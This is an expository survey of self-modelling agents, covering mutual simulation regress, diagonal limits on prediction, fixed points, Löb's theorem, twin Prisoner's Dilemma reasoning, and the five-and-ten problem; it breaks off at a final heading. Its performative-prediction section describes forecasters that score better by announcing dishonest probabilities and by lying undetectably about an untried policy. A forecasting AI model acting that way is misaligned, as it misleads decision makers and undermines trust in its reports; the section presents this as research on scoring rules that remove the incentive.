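# Agents that model themselves and others like them: self-reference, fixed points and mutual prediction

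## The problem: a model that has to contain its own modeller

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of what will happen, including its own actions. Much of decision theory and artificial intelligence leaves those actions out, treating the agent as separate from the world it forecasts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems, compares such an agent to a man playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Real agents are part of the world they have to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls agents "decoupled" if they predict only their surroundings and "embedded" if they predict a world containing themselves.

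An embedded agent therefore has a self-model, the part of its predictive model that forecasts its own actions or beliefs. Prediction gets harder when there are other agents. If they are capable, they are predicting the first agent too, so its model of them has to include their model of it, which includes its model of them. Philosophers, logicians, game theorists and computer scientists have all encountered this loop, and the usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

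### Two programs that run each other

Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs come from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an online explainer. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who both follow that reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

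Now let programs play, and give each program the other's source code. The programmer of program A wants it to cooperate with cooperators and with nobody else, so A has a single rule: run the opponent, see what it does against A, and make the same move. The programmer of B had the same idea. Then:

1. A starts. It needs B's move against A, so it starts a simulated B.
2. The simulated B needs A's move against B, so it starts a simulated A inside the simulation.
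3. That simulated A is exactly where the real A was at step 1, so it starts another simulated B.

No copy can return a move until the copy beneath it has returned one, and there is no lowest copy, so neither A nor B ever halts. Faster hardware would only create the copies faster. The programs hang because each runs the other. They would still hang if both programmers had replaced the copying rule with "run the opponent, then defect regardless". Against an opponent that consists of the one instruction "cooperate", A finishes almost at once.

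This problem is a regress, in which the model is never finished. Two other problems often occur with it. One is contradiction, where the prediction is finished but cannot be true. The other is multiplicity, where several different predictions would each come true. It helps to distinguish the three because solving one may not solve the others.

### Contradiction

Giving every player a perfect predictor that answers instantly would remove the regress, but it can still lead to a contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows this with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, the second if they differ. Both are deterministic programs, and each can predict the other's choice from the other's code. Suppose the first player plays heads. The second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts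 that and so plays tails, contradicting the assumption. Assuming that the first player plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Stopping the simulation after a fixed number of levels would make both programs halt, but the forecast would then depend on the number the programmer chose.

The same problem arises with a single machine. If the machine uses a predictor to find out whether it will output 0 or 1, and then outputs the other, the prediction is always wrong. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that a predictor fails because something can consult it and do the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the classic example, Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If a program H could do this, we could build a program G that takes a program's text and uses H to find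 out whether that program halts when run on its own text. G then loops forever if H finds that the program halts, and stops if H finds that it doesn't. When run on its own text, G would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

A neighbouring argument in the same entry connects the contradiction to the regress. There is a universal program U which, given the number *i* of any program and an input *x*, runs program *i* on *x*. Define d(x) = U(x, x) + 1. Since d is itself a program, it has some number *j*, and so

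d(j) = U(j, j) + 1 = d(j) + 1.

No number equals itself plus one, so the computation of d(j) can never end. A universal simulator must therefore run forever on some inputs, which means A and B did not hang merely because they were badly programmed. Any computable predictor that covers all programs, including those that consult it, must hang or be wrong on some of them. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, a machine with a device that solves the halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict other machines with the same device.

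The argument also applies to physical systems. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes an interferometer, an optical instrument that splits light between two paths and recombines it at two detectors. A predictor forecasts which detector will click, and a controller reads the forecast and sets the instrument so that the other one clicks. The forecast is therefore wrong, and quantum randomness is not the cause. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) shows more generally that for every inference device there is some yes-or-no question about its universe that it cannot reliably answer. This holds even in a deterministic universe, where Laplace thought a great enough mind could foresee everything.

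These results are easy to overstate, because the diagonal argument works only if the system being forecast receives the forecast before it acts and is disposed to prove it wrong. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and build the road differently to falsify it. If the builders never see the map, it can be accurate.

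### Multiplicity

An obliging machine, unlike the contrary one, outputs whatever is predicted for it, so either prediction, "0" or "1", would be correct. Programs A and B are in the same position if a predictor replaces their simulations. Each copies the other, so either "both cooperate" or "both defect" would come true if predicted, and nothing in either program favours one over the other.

Multiplicity is the easiest of the difficulties to miss, because the programs still halt and the forecast is accurate. But more than one forecast would have been accurate, and no fact about the programs makes one of them the right one, so whoever or whatever issues the forecast decides the outcome. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a power that a predictor has over an agent. If the predictor tells the agent its prediction, it can steer the agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true.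 They add that the agent has some power too, since how it responds to each prediction determines which ones would come true.

### Predicting the game and playing in it

Economists met this problem when they tried to define a perfectly rational player. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1988) explored what follows if such players are computing machines. In a passage quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, the players begin a game by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which completely specify each machine. A universal machine, which can run any other machine, can then predict its opponent, but it cannot predict perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore concluded that perfect rationality in this sense is unattainable.

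A spectator can run program A against an opponent and report the result without affecting it, because neither program takes the report as an input. When the spectator becomes a player, its opponent is also trying to compute the spectator's output. This makes it impossible to predict every possible opponent perfectly. But a player can predict an opponent that ignores it, and may be able to make imperfect or probabilistic predictions about one that doesn't.

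### Why self-reference is harmless

It would be a mistake to blame all this on programs that refer to themselves and ban them, because Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. For any computable procedure f(x, y) that takes a program text x and an input y, there is a program *n* whose output on input *y* is f(n, y), so *n* carries out the procedure on its own text. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, tells students that a program can have access to its own code.

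The worry is that a text containing itself must contain a text containing itself, and so on forever. The way round it is to store part of the text once and use it twice. An English version:

> Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this writes down the whole of it, and it is two lines long.

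The general proof has the same shape. Take any computable way *f* of altering program texts. For any program *x*, let b(x) be the text of a program that runs *x* on *x*'s own text, then runs the result as a new program. Let *k* be the program that computes f(b(x)) from *x*, and let *n* be b(k). When *n* runs, it first runs *k* on *k*, which gives f(b(k)), or f(n), and then runs f(n). So *n* and its altered version f(n) behave identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the logician Robert Soare, who describes this proof as "a diagonal argument that fails". To see why, let *f* be the alteration "do the same, but return the opposite answer". The theorem still supplies a program whose behaviour *f* leaves unchanged, because that program never returns an answer.

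*The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's trick to build sets of tiles that simulate themselves. It notes that there is "no chicken-and-egg paradox", because one can write a program's instructions before knowing its full text. The trick also extends to pairs of programs, so A and B can each contain the other's complete source code. They hang because each runs the other's code, which then runs the first program's code again, without end.

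Another objection, from Demski and Garrabrant, is that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, since a model of itself in every detail would have to be as big as the agent. Calude, Campbell, Svozil and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, grant that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but hold that it can contain an algorithmic description of itself. Both claims seem right, because a program's text is fixed and can be short, while its full state at a given moment includes every memory cell occupied by the self-model. Following John von Neumann, Calude and colleagues add that a system can use a description supplied from outside, but in general can't obtain one by inspecting itself. Even a complete description is not enough for the system to predict its own future, so Karl Svozil's *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016)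 warns against confusing determinism with predictability.

### Fixed points and equilibria

If self-reference is allowed but perfect prediction is not, the obvious alternative is to predict probabilities. An agent that is told it will cooperate with probability *p* may respond by cooperating with a different probability, f(p). The prediction is still true after the agent hears it only if f(p) = p. Such a *p* is called a fixed point of f.

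The graph of f is a curve in a square, with *p* along the bottom and f(p) up the side. A diagonal runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. Read from left to right, the curve cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The full theorem gives the same guarantee for continuous functions in any number of dimensions, which we need when the forecast covers several agents.

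An agent that is certain to cooperate when *p* is below one half, and certain to defect otherwise, has a curve that jumps over the diagonal, so no announcement to it can be true. If the agent instead follows f(p) = 1 − p, the curve meets the diagonal at one half. Reflective oracles, idealised devices for answering questions about machines that consult them, handle the contrary machine by answering at random in this way. An agent that leans towards whatever it hears, with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, so any of these three announcements would be true. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous curve meets the diagonal at least once, but gives no reason to prefer one fixed point over another. With randomisation, an announcement such as "it will cooperate with probability one half" can also be true and still leave a bettor with no idea what the agent will do.

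Game theory applies the same idea to several players at once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, a player who picks heads half the time leaves the opponent with an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 whatever the opponent does. If both play this way, neither can gain by switching, and the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* notes that this is the game's only equilibrium. John Nash proved that, under certain restrictions on strategies and payoffs, every game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A player who switches alone from mutual defection loses 1, although the same player would gain 1 by switching alone from mutual cooperation.

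In an equilibrium, the players' forecasts of one another remain correct when they act on them. But the equilibrium doesn't explain how the players arrived at those forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant object that the agents are simply given a description of their world, when we would like a theory of agents who learn what it is like.

### Löb's theorem

Some agents reason about each other by proof instead of simulation. The central fact for these agents is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, has sentences about its own proofs because proofs can be coded as numbers. The sentence □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem, as stated by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, is that if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

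By Löb's theorem, the system proves □P → P only for the sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P seems like a modest expression of self-trust. It means that if the system can prove P, then P is true. One would expect a reliable system to prove this for every P, including false ones, since it has no proofs of false sentences and the implication therefore holds trivially. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, and so is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would, by Löb's theorem, also prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine presents as a special case of Löb's.

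Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts on proofs from placing blanket trust in its own proof system, and therefore in that of a copy or successor that uses the same one. But the theorem also settles some questions that seem open. For example, it shows that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable, even though the sentence, like the obliging machine, seems free to be true or false. Certain programs use this result to cooperate.

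### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent in the dilemma might face its twin, another agent running the same decision procedure. If the agent knows this, it doesn't need to simulate the twin, because both will make the same choice. This removes the regress but leaves two consistent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should choose between them.

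Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. Let *q* be the probability that the twin cooperates given that I cooperate, and *s* the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. Then

- cooperating is worth 2q,
- defecting is worth 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s.

For an exact copy *q* is 1 and *s* is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. The evidential theorist cooperates.

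Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. My act has no influence on the twin, so the same probability *p* that the twin cooperates applies to both calculations. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 1 + 2p, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* supports this answer because cooperating is a good sign that the twin is cooperating too, but a good decision aims at good results rather than signs of them.

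Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is an old dispute in a new setting. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a thousand dollars, and also receives a million if and only if a reliable process has predicted that they will leave the thousand. Lewis observed that the best sort of predictive process is a replica of the person in the same situation, and that a fellow prisoner who thinks the same way is such a replica. He said he would still defect, however alike the two prisoners were and however certain he was of the likeness, because he would do better by defecting whether or not his partner defected.

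However, twins who both cooperate get 2 each, and twins who both defect get only 1. Causal decision theorists know this. Their usual reply to the parallel point about Newcomb's problem is that the set-up rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to make oneself into the kind of agent who gets the reward, even though the rewarded act is itself irrational. The two sides therefore agree on the payoffs and the causal facts, but disagree about whether it makes sense to hold the twin's move fixed while varying one's own. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum compares twins to two calculators that both show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. Neither causes the other's answer, yet nobody would reason about what happens if one shows 5 and the other still shows 4. For deterministic copies with identical inputs, the causal theorist's most attractive outcome, defecting on a cooperator, cannot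 occur. The causal theorist can answer that deliberation always involves supposing acts one won't perform, and that supposing a different act of one's own does nothing to the twin.

### Later selves, twins and near-copies

The twin is the cleanest case of an agent facing something like itself, and its conclusions don't automatically transfer to the others.

What an agent does, writes down or commits to today causally affects what its later self will do, so causal and evidential decision theorists have less to disagree about. But the later self will usually know more, and an agent that could fully predict its later decisions would already have done the thinking it meant to leave for later. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each step on arrival. The agent needs grounds for trusting a reasoner whose conclusions it can't yet work out.

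A twin has no such causal tie and no head start. It runs exactly the same procedure as the agent, but two copies of one program can still act differently if they receive different inputs. The argument for expecting identical moves therefore depends on their being in the same situation as well as running the same code.

Most real cases involve agents that are merely similar, and the strength of the evidential argument depends on how similar they are. Lewis calculated how reliable a replica must be before evidential and causal decision theory recommend different actions. The threshold applies to the average of the probability that the other agent matches me if I cooperate and the probability that it matches me if I defect. With Lewis's dollar amounts, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating once that average exceeds 0.5005, barely above chance. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold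 is 0.75. If both probabilities are 90 per cent, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. At 70 per cent, the figures are 1.4 and 1.6, so both theories recommend defecting.

That leaves the question of where the number comes from. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies and rapidly less over imperfect ones, then ask how this would work. Meulemans and colleagues look for an answer in the agents' origins. Two AI systems may be instances of the same base model, or two agents may have separately arrived at similar solutions to the same task. In either case, one agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions after each possible history, carries information about the other's. An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else can pick up that information without seeing the other's code.

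## Predicting one's own choice while still making it

A self-model can cause problems even when an agent has no twin and no opponent. Suppose an agent is choosing between two acts and wants to know, before it has finished choosing, which one it will pick. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether the agent can know this, and some deny that it can even assign a probability to its own choice.

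### No general shortcut

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot work out its own future in full, even in a world that obeys classical physics. Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a different argument in a 1960 paper on free choice. In his argument, a scientist reads a person's brain state and correctly works out what the person will do next, without telling them. MacKay held that the person still wouldn't be bound to accept the forecast if they heard it, because believing it would alter the brain state it was based on. The scientist could look for a forecast that allows for this change and would come true if believed. But that forecast might not come true if the person rejected it, so rejecting it need not be a mistake either.

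The physicist Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies Turing's halting argument to programs that make decisions and adds, roughly, a time limit. Suppose a forecaster could always report, well before step T, what any program will have answered by step T. A program could then ask the forecaster about itself and give the opposite answer by step T, so no such forecaster can exist.

Lloyd concludes that predicting one's own decision is in general strictly harder than making it. In a passage in *Free agency and determinism* (2021), he adds that a decider who wanted to know her decision beforehand would have to simulate the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. He thinks this is why we have the impression of free will, and that a deterministic machine could have the same impression for the same reason.

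The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every decider, but it is still possible to forecast a particular decider quickly and correctly. If a program counts to a billion and then cooperates, anyone who reads it can see that it will cooperate. A faster computer can also run an agent's program and finish before the agent does. People can forecast themselves from habit. A man who has ordered the same breakfast for ten years knows what he will order tomorrow, and he doesn't feel any less free when he orders it. Lloyd's explanation of the feeling of freedom is therefore at best incomplete.

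### The claim that deliberation crowds out prediction

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that, in Levi's words, deliberation crowds out prediction, however fast the agent can compute. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. According to the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing among several options gives none of them probability zero or one. According to the strong thesis, the agent gives them no probabilities at all. A woman considering a job offer might think it 70 per cent likely that her sister would accept it, but she would have no such figure for herself until she had decided. Levi applies this only to the choice at hand, so he allows her to have probabilities for what she will choose next year.

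If the strong thesis is true, some standard theories need to be revised. Robert Aumann's argument that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which they coordinate through signals, assumes they share probabilities for every combination of acts, including their own. Richard Jeffrey's original version of evidential decision theory also gives the agent probabilities for its own acts.

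Such probabilities are hard to avoid in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *t* be my probability that the twin cooperates and *c* my probability that I do. As before, *q* and *s* are the probabilities that the twin cooperates given that I cooperate and given that I defect. Then t = qc + s(1 − c), and so

c = (t − s) / (q − s).

For an exact copy, *q* is 1 and *s* is 0, so *c* equals *t*. If I think my copy is 70 per cent likely to cooperate, I must think the same of myself, so if the strong thesis rules out assigning a probability to my own choice, it also rules out assigning one to my copy's. The evidential calculation still works, because it uses only *q* and *s*. Rabinowicz likewise argues that evidential decision theory in general needs probabilities for consequences given acts, and that an agent can have those without having probabilities for the acts.

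In his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi draws the more radical conclusion that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He argues that to use the predictor's reliability in deciding what to do, one needs unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these fix a probability for one's own choice.

### The betting argument

The main argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that a probability is a willingness to bet. Suppose someone will pay up to 90 dollars for a bet that returns 200 dollars if it rains, and will also sell the bet at that price. Their betting rate for rain is 90/200, so their probability of rain is 0.45.

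Spohn noticed that betting rates break down for bets on one's own acts. Suppose that act B is worth 4 more to me than act A, and I am offered a bet on A that costs 10 and returns 15. If I take the bet and do A, I gain 5, which more than makes up the difference, so that is what I should do. If the bet instead costs 4 and returns 6, the ratio of price to return is still two thirds, but I would gain only 2, so I should refuse the bet and do B. The ratio would settle whether to accept a bet on rain, but here only the size of the gain matters, so A has no betting rate.

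Rabinowicz objects that I should take the first bet only if I am certain that I will go on to do A. But then I would be certain of my own choice, which the weak thesis rules out.

Levi's version makes the bet part of the choice. A woman who cares only about money can take either a ten-dollar bill or a five-dollar bill. Someone offers her a bet that costs 99 cents and returns a dollar if she takes the ten. The table shows what she ends up with, in dollars.

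| | Accepts the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the ten** | 10.01 | 10.00 |
| **Takes the five** | 4.01 | 5.00 |

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Her best option is to accept the bet and take the ten. This is true at any price below a dollar, so her betting rate for taking the ten is 1.
2. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the ten.
3. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she won't perform is not one of her options. So the five was never an option.
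4. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than another. No inferior option is ever available, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable, so he rejects the assumption that she has a probability for taking the ten.

Rabinowicz attacks the first step. The agent is willing to accept the bet and take the ten as a package, but it doesn't follow that she would pay 99 cents for the bet alone. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate together but won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. A betting rate should measure her willingness to buy the bet, and an agent unsure what she will do next might refuse it.

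Levi replies that such doubts are ruled out because the package is one of her options, and to regard something as an option is to believe that one will carry it out if one chooses it. If she considers the bet apart from the choice between the bills, she isn't deliberating about the bills, and Levi agrees that she can then have a probability for what she will do.

I think Levi wins this exchange, but the second step matters more. Levi and Rabinowicz agree that a deliberating agent's bets on its own acts don't measure how likely it thinks the acts are. Levi infers that the agent should not assign probabilities to those acts, while Rabinowicz infers that probabilities are not always betting rates. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why the bets are uninformative. Frank Ramsey's theory defines degrees of belief by choices among gambles, but a bet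 on my own act adds a known reward to that act. My response therefore shows how much I want the reward, not what I expected to do. The betting argument works for anyone who accepts Ramsey's definition, but it gives no reason to accept that definition when measuring a belief changes it.

Levi has also narrowed his claim. In the 2007 reply he says that an agent can coherently have probabilities for its own options, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

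### Do these probabilities have a use?

Spohn had already argued that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts play no part in its decision, because the agent picks the act it likes best, however probable it thought that act was.

Rabinowicz answers that an agent's opinion about what it will choose can be harmless even if it is useless, and that the agent may have had good evidence for that opinion a minute before deliberating. He also suggests some uses for such opinions, such as letting an agent spend little time on an option that looks unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose. Probabilities for one's own acts also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man learns that Death has predicted whether he will visit Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident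 that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better. The reverse happens when he leans towards Aleppo. If the cities are otherwise alike, he can settle only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either, which is a fixed point of his deliberation.

The decision theorist James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote, builds a theory of deliberation on this kind of feedback. He argues that beliefs about one's own decisions are special because, under the right conditions, they are self-fulfilling. As an act comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on it, and this confidence is itself evidence that it will. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain what it will do. Joyce agrees with Levi and Spohn that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts must not affect how it rates its options. He holds that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should"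 is always a fallacy, and that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis. He argues that if it were true, gaps in an agent's probabilities would be common, and they would damage the foundations of Bayesian theory. The theory tells agents to revise their probabilities only in response to evidence, but an agent's probability for an act would vanish when it started to deliberate and reappear when it stopped. The gaps would also spread to propositions about things other than the agent's own acts. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either.

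Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. She learned something new at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent, and she hasn't arrived at a new figure. Anyone who takes time to update goes through this state, and deliberating is a way of updating one's view of what one will do.

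They also argue for the thesis on a deeper ground, that the question of what to do displaces the question of what I will do. If someone asks whether I believe it is raining, I look at the weather rather than examine my mind. Similarly, if a hotel owner asks me at breakfast whether I will have toast, I think about whether to have it. If she then asks whether I *expect* to order toast today, I can only take this as the same question.

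Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives what seems to be a counterexample to both the weak thesis and the strong one. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is confident that she will, and the woman trusts her friend, so she believes it too. But she hasn't yet come to see the reasons as her friend expects her to, and she still has to make up her mind. Her confidence doesn't stop her from deliberating, and might even grow as the reasons become clearer to her. Liu and Price could say that her belief is idle while she deliberates, like the old times on an airport arrivals board that is updating. That leaves open whether an idle belief still counts as a probability, and they regard much of this debate as verbal. For example, an agent with a phone that predicts its choices has probabilities for its own acts if we count the phone as part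 of the agent. Similarly, Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey and Levi don't.

Spohn's argument about usefulness survives only in a narrow form: the probability that I will do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Joyce accepts this as firmly as Levi does. I may still have such a probability, and it may guide my attention or help me plan for a later choice. But a theory of agents that predict themselves fails if the forecast itself makes an option look good or bad.

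### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Public forecasts can be self-fulfilling, like the private beliefs Joyce discusses. If a newspaper announces that a bank will probably fail, its readers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask what a forecaster that aims only to be accurate will announce in such cases.

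A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster in such a way that it expects to do best by reporting its true belief. Squared error is the usual example. If I announce probability *p*, my error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the event has true probability *q*, the expected error works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the announcement is from the truth, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If I can't influence *q*, I can't change the second term, so I do best by announcing *q*.

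Now suppose that announcing *p* makes the event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.7*p*. An honest forecast must satisfy *p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*, and the only solution is two thirds. But the forecaster does better by announcing a different probability.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
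| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

Announcing 1 is slightly wrong, since the event is only 90 per cent likely, and this error makes the first term 0.01. But the event is now much less uncertain, so the second term falls from 0.222 to 0.09. Even announcing 0, which is further from the truth, scores better than the honest forecast. The forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, whether or not the event happens, and the easiest way to be accurate is to make the event more predictable.

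Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there are situations with a single honest forecast in which the forecaster scores better by announcing something else. Under fairly mild assumptions about how announcements affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at probabilities of zero or one. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities.

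For events with only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best announcement as close to honesty as we like. But the stakes under such a rule are very uneven, so a human forecaster might stand to win millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best announcement arbitrarily close to honesty.

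Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to change the forecaster's goal. It can treat the current probability of the event as fixed, choose the best announcement for it, see how the probability responds, and repeat. Starting from an announcement of 1 in the example, it would next announce 0.9, then 0.83, then 0.781, and so on towards two thirds. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but more than one announcement may still come true. In their bank example, announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent each would. The forecaster would end at 10 per cent if it started below 60, and at 90 per cent if it started above, so whether the bank is likely to survive would depend on its first guess.

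Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proposed asking for a separate forecast for each decision that could be made. Suppose that a forecast of many Covid-19 cases makes the government impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases makes it do nothing, and cases soar. Either forecast would be wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it, whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

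These conditional forecasts give a deliberating agent what it needs, the likely result of each option, without predicting which one it will choose. But Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules still fail to make forecasters report them honestly. Suppose that many cases are 50 per cent likely with distancing and 90 per cent likely without it. An honest forecaster leads the government to impose distancing, and then faces an expected squared error of 0.25. A dishonest one could put the risk with distancing at 95 per cent, which would lead the government to do nothing. Only the forecaster's other figure, an honest 90 per cent, would then be scored, with an expected squared error of 0.09. Nobody would discover the lie, because it concerned a policy that the government never tried. Boeken and colleagues describe scoring methods that can fix this, some of which tie the forecaster's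 reward to the decision maker's interests.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that forecasts the results of its own options can fall into a similar trap without any dishonesty. It may reject an option because it predicts a bad result, and then it never tests that prediction. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that knows its own source code and chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

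The agent considers sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". It spends a long time looking for a proof of such a sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The world simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes. One would expect the search to fail, since the ten is obviously better. But consider this sentence, which I will call P:

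> If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0.

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part is true, whatever follows. So the second half of P is true as well.
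4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

What the agent proved about taking the ten is true by default, because the agent doesn't take it. The trouble is that the agent uses that sentence to decide what to do. Ramsey came close to this point in 1929, in a passage that Liu and Price discuss. He said that "if I do p, q will result" can be read as "either I don't do p, or q", and that we make the first part true rather than discover it. The agent makes "either I don't take the ten, or I get 0" true by not taking the ten.

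Rabinowicz had asked what harm it could do to know one's own choice in advance. In this example, that knowledge costs the agent five dollars, because knowing that it won't take the ten makes the ten look worthless. The narrow form of Spohn's argument forbids exactly this. But the fault is in how the agent evaluates its options, so the example doesn't show that every agent must avoid predicting itself.

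Agents that use probabilities face a similar problem. The expected value of an act depends on the probability of each result given the act, and the usual definition of that conditional probability divides by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the calculation divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs, each with a drawback.

One fix is to have the agent search the shortest proofs first and act on the first one that compares its options. A short proof shows that taking the ten pays 10, so the agent takes the ten. But this depends on the world being simple. If we replace the world with one that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

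Another approach is to rely on uncertainty. No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, so every act has a nonzero probability and the agent can divide by it. The results may still be absurd. Suppose an agent would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. If it always goes left for that reason, its choice isn't based on anything it has learned about the right-hand path itself.

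A designer could also force the agent to try each act now and then, at moments it can't predict. One rule that does this makes the agent act differently whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The contrary machine uses the same trick to defeat predictors. Here it keeps the agent from predicting itself too well, which in effect builds the weak thesis into the agent's design. Over many similar choices, the agent learns from experience what the ten is worth, but it must sometimes take the five. If it does so once in a hundred choices, it loses an average of five cents a choice.

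The problem is worse when others can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unforeseen and pay well, but the interviewer would foresee a habit of stealing and reject the applicant. The same problem arises in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both twins normally cooperate, but each defects at random one time in a hundred, independently of the other. A twin gets 1.98 on average when it cooperates and 2.98 when it defects, so each learns to defect. Once both normally defect, they each get about 1.

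### Commitment as credence

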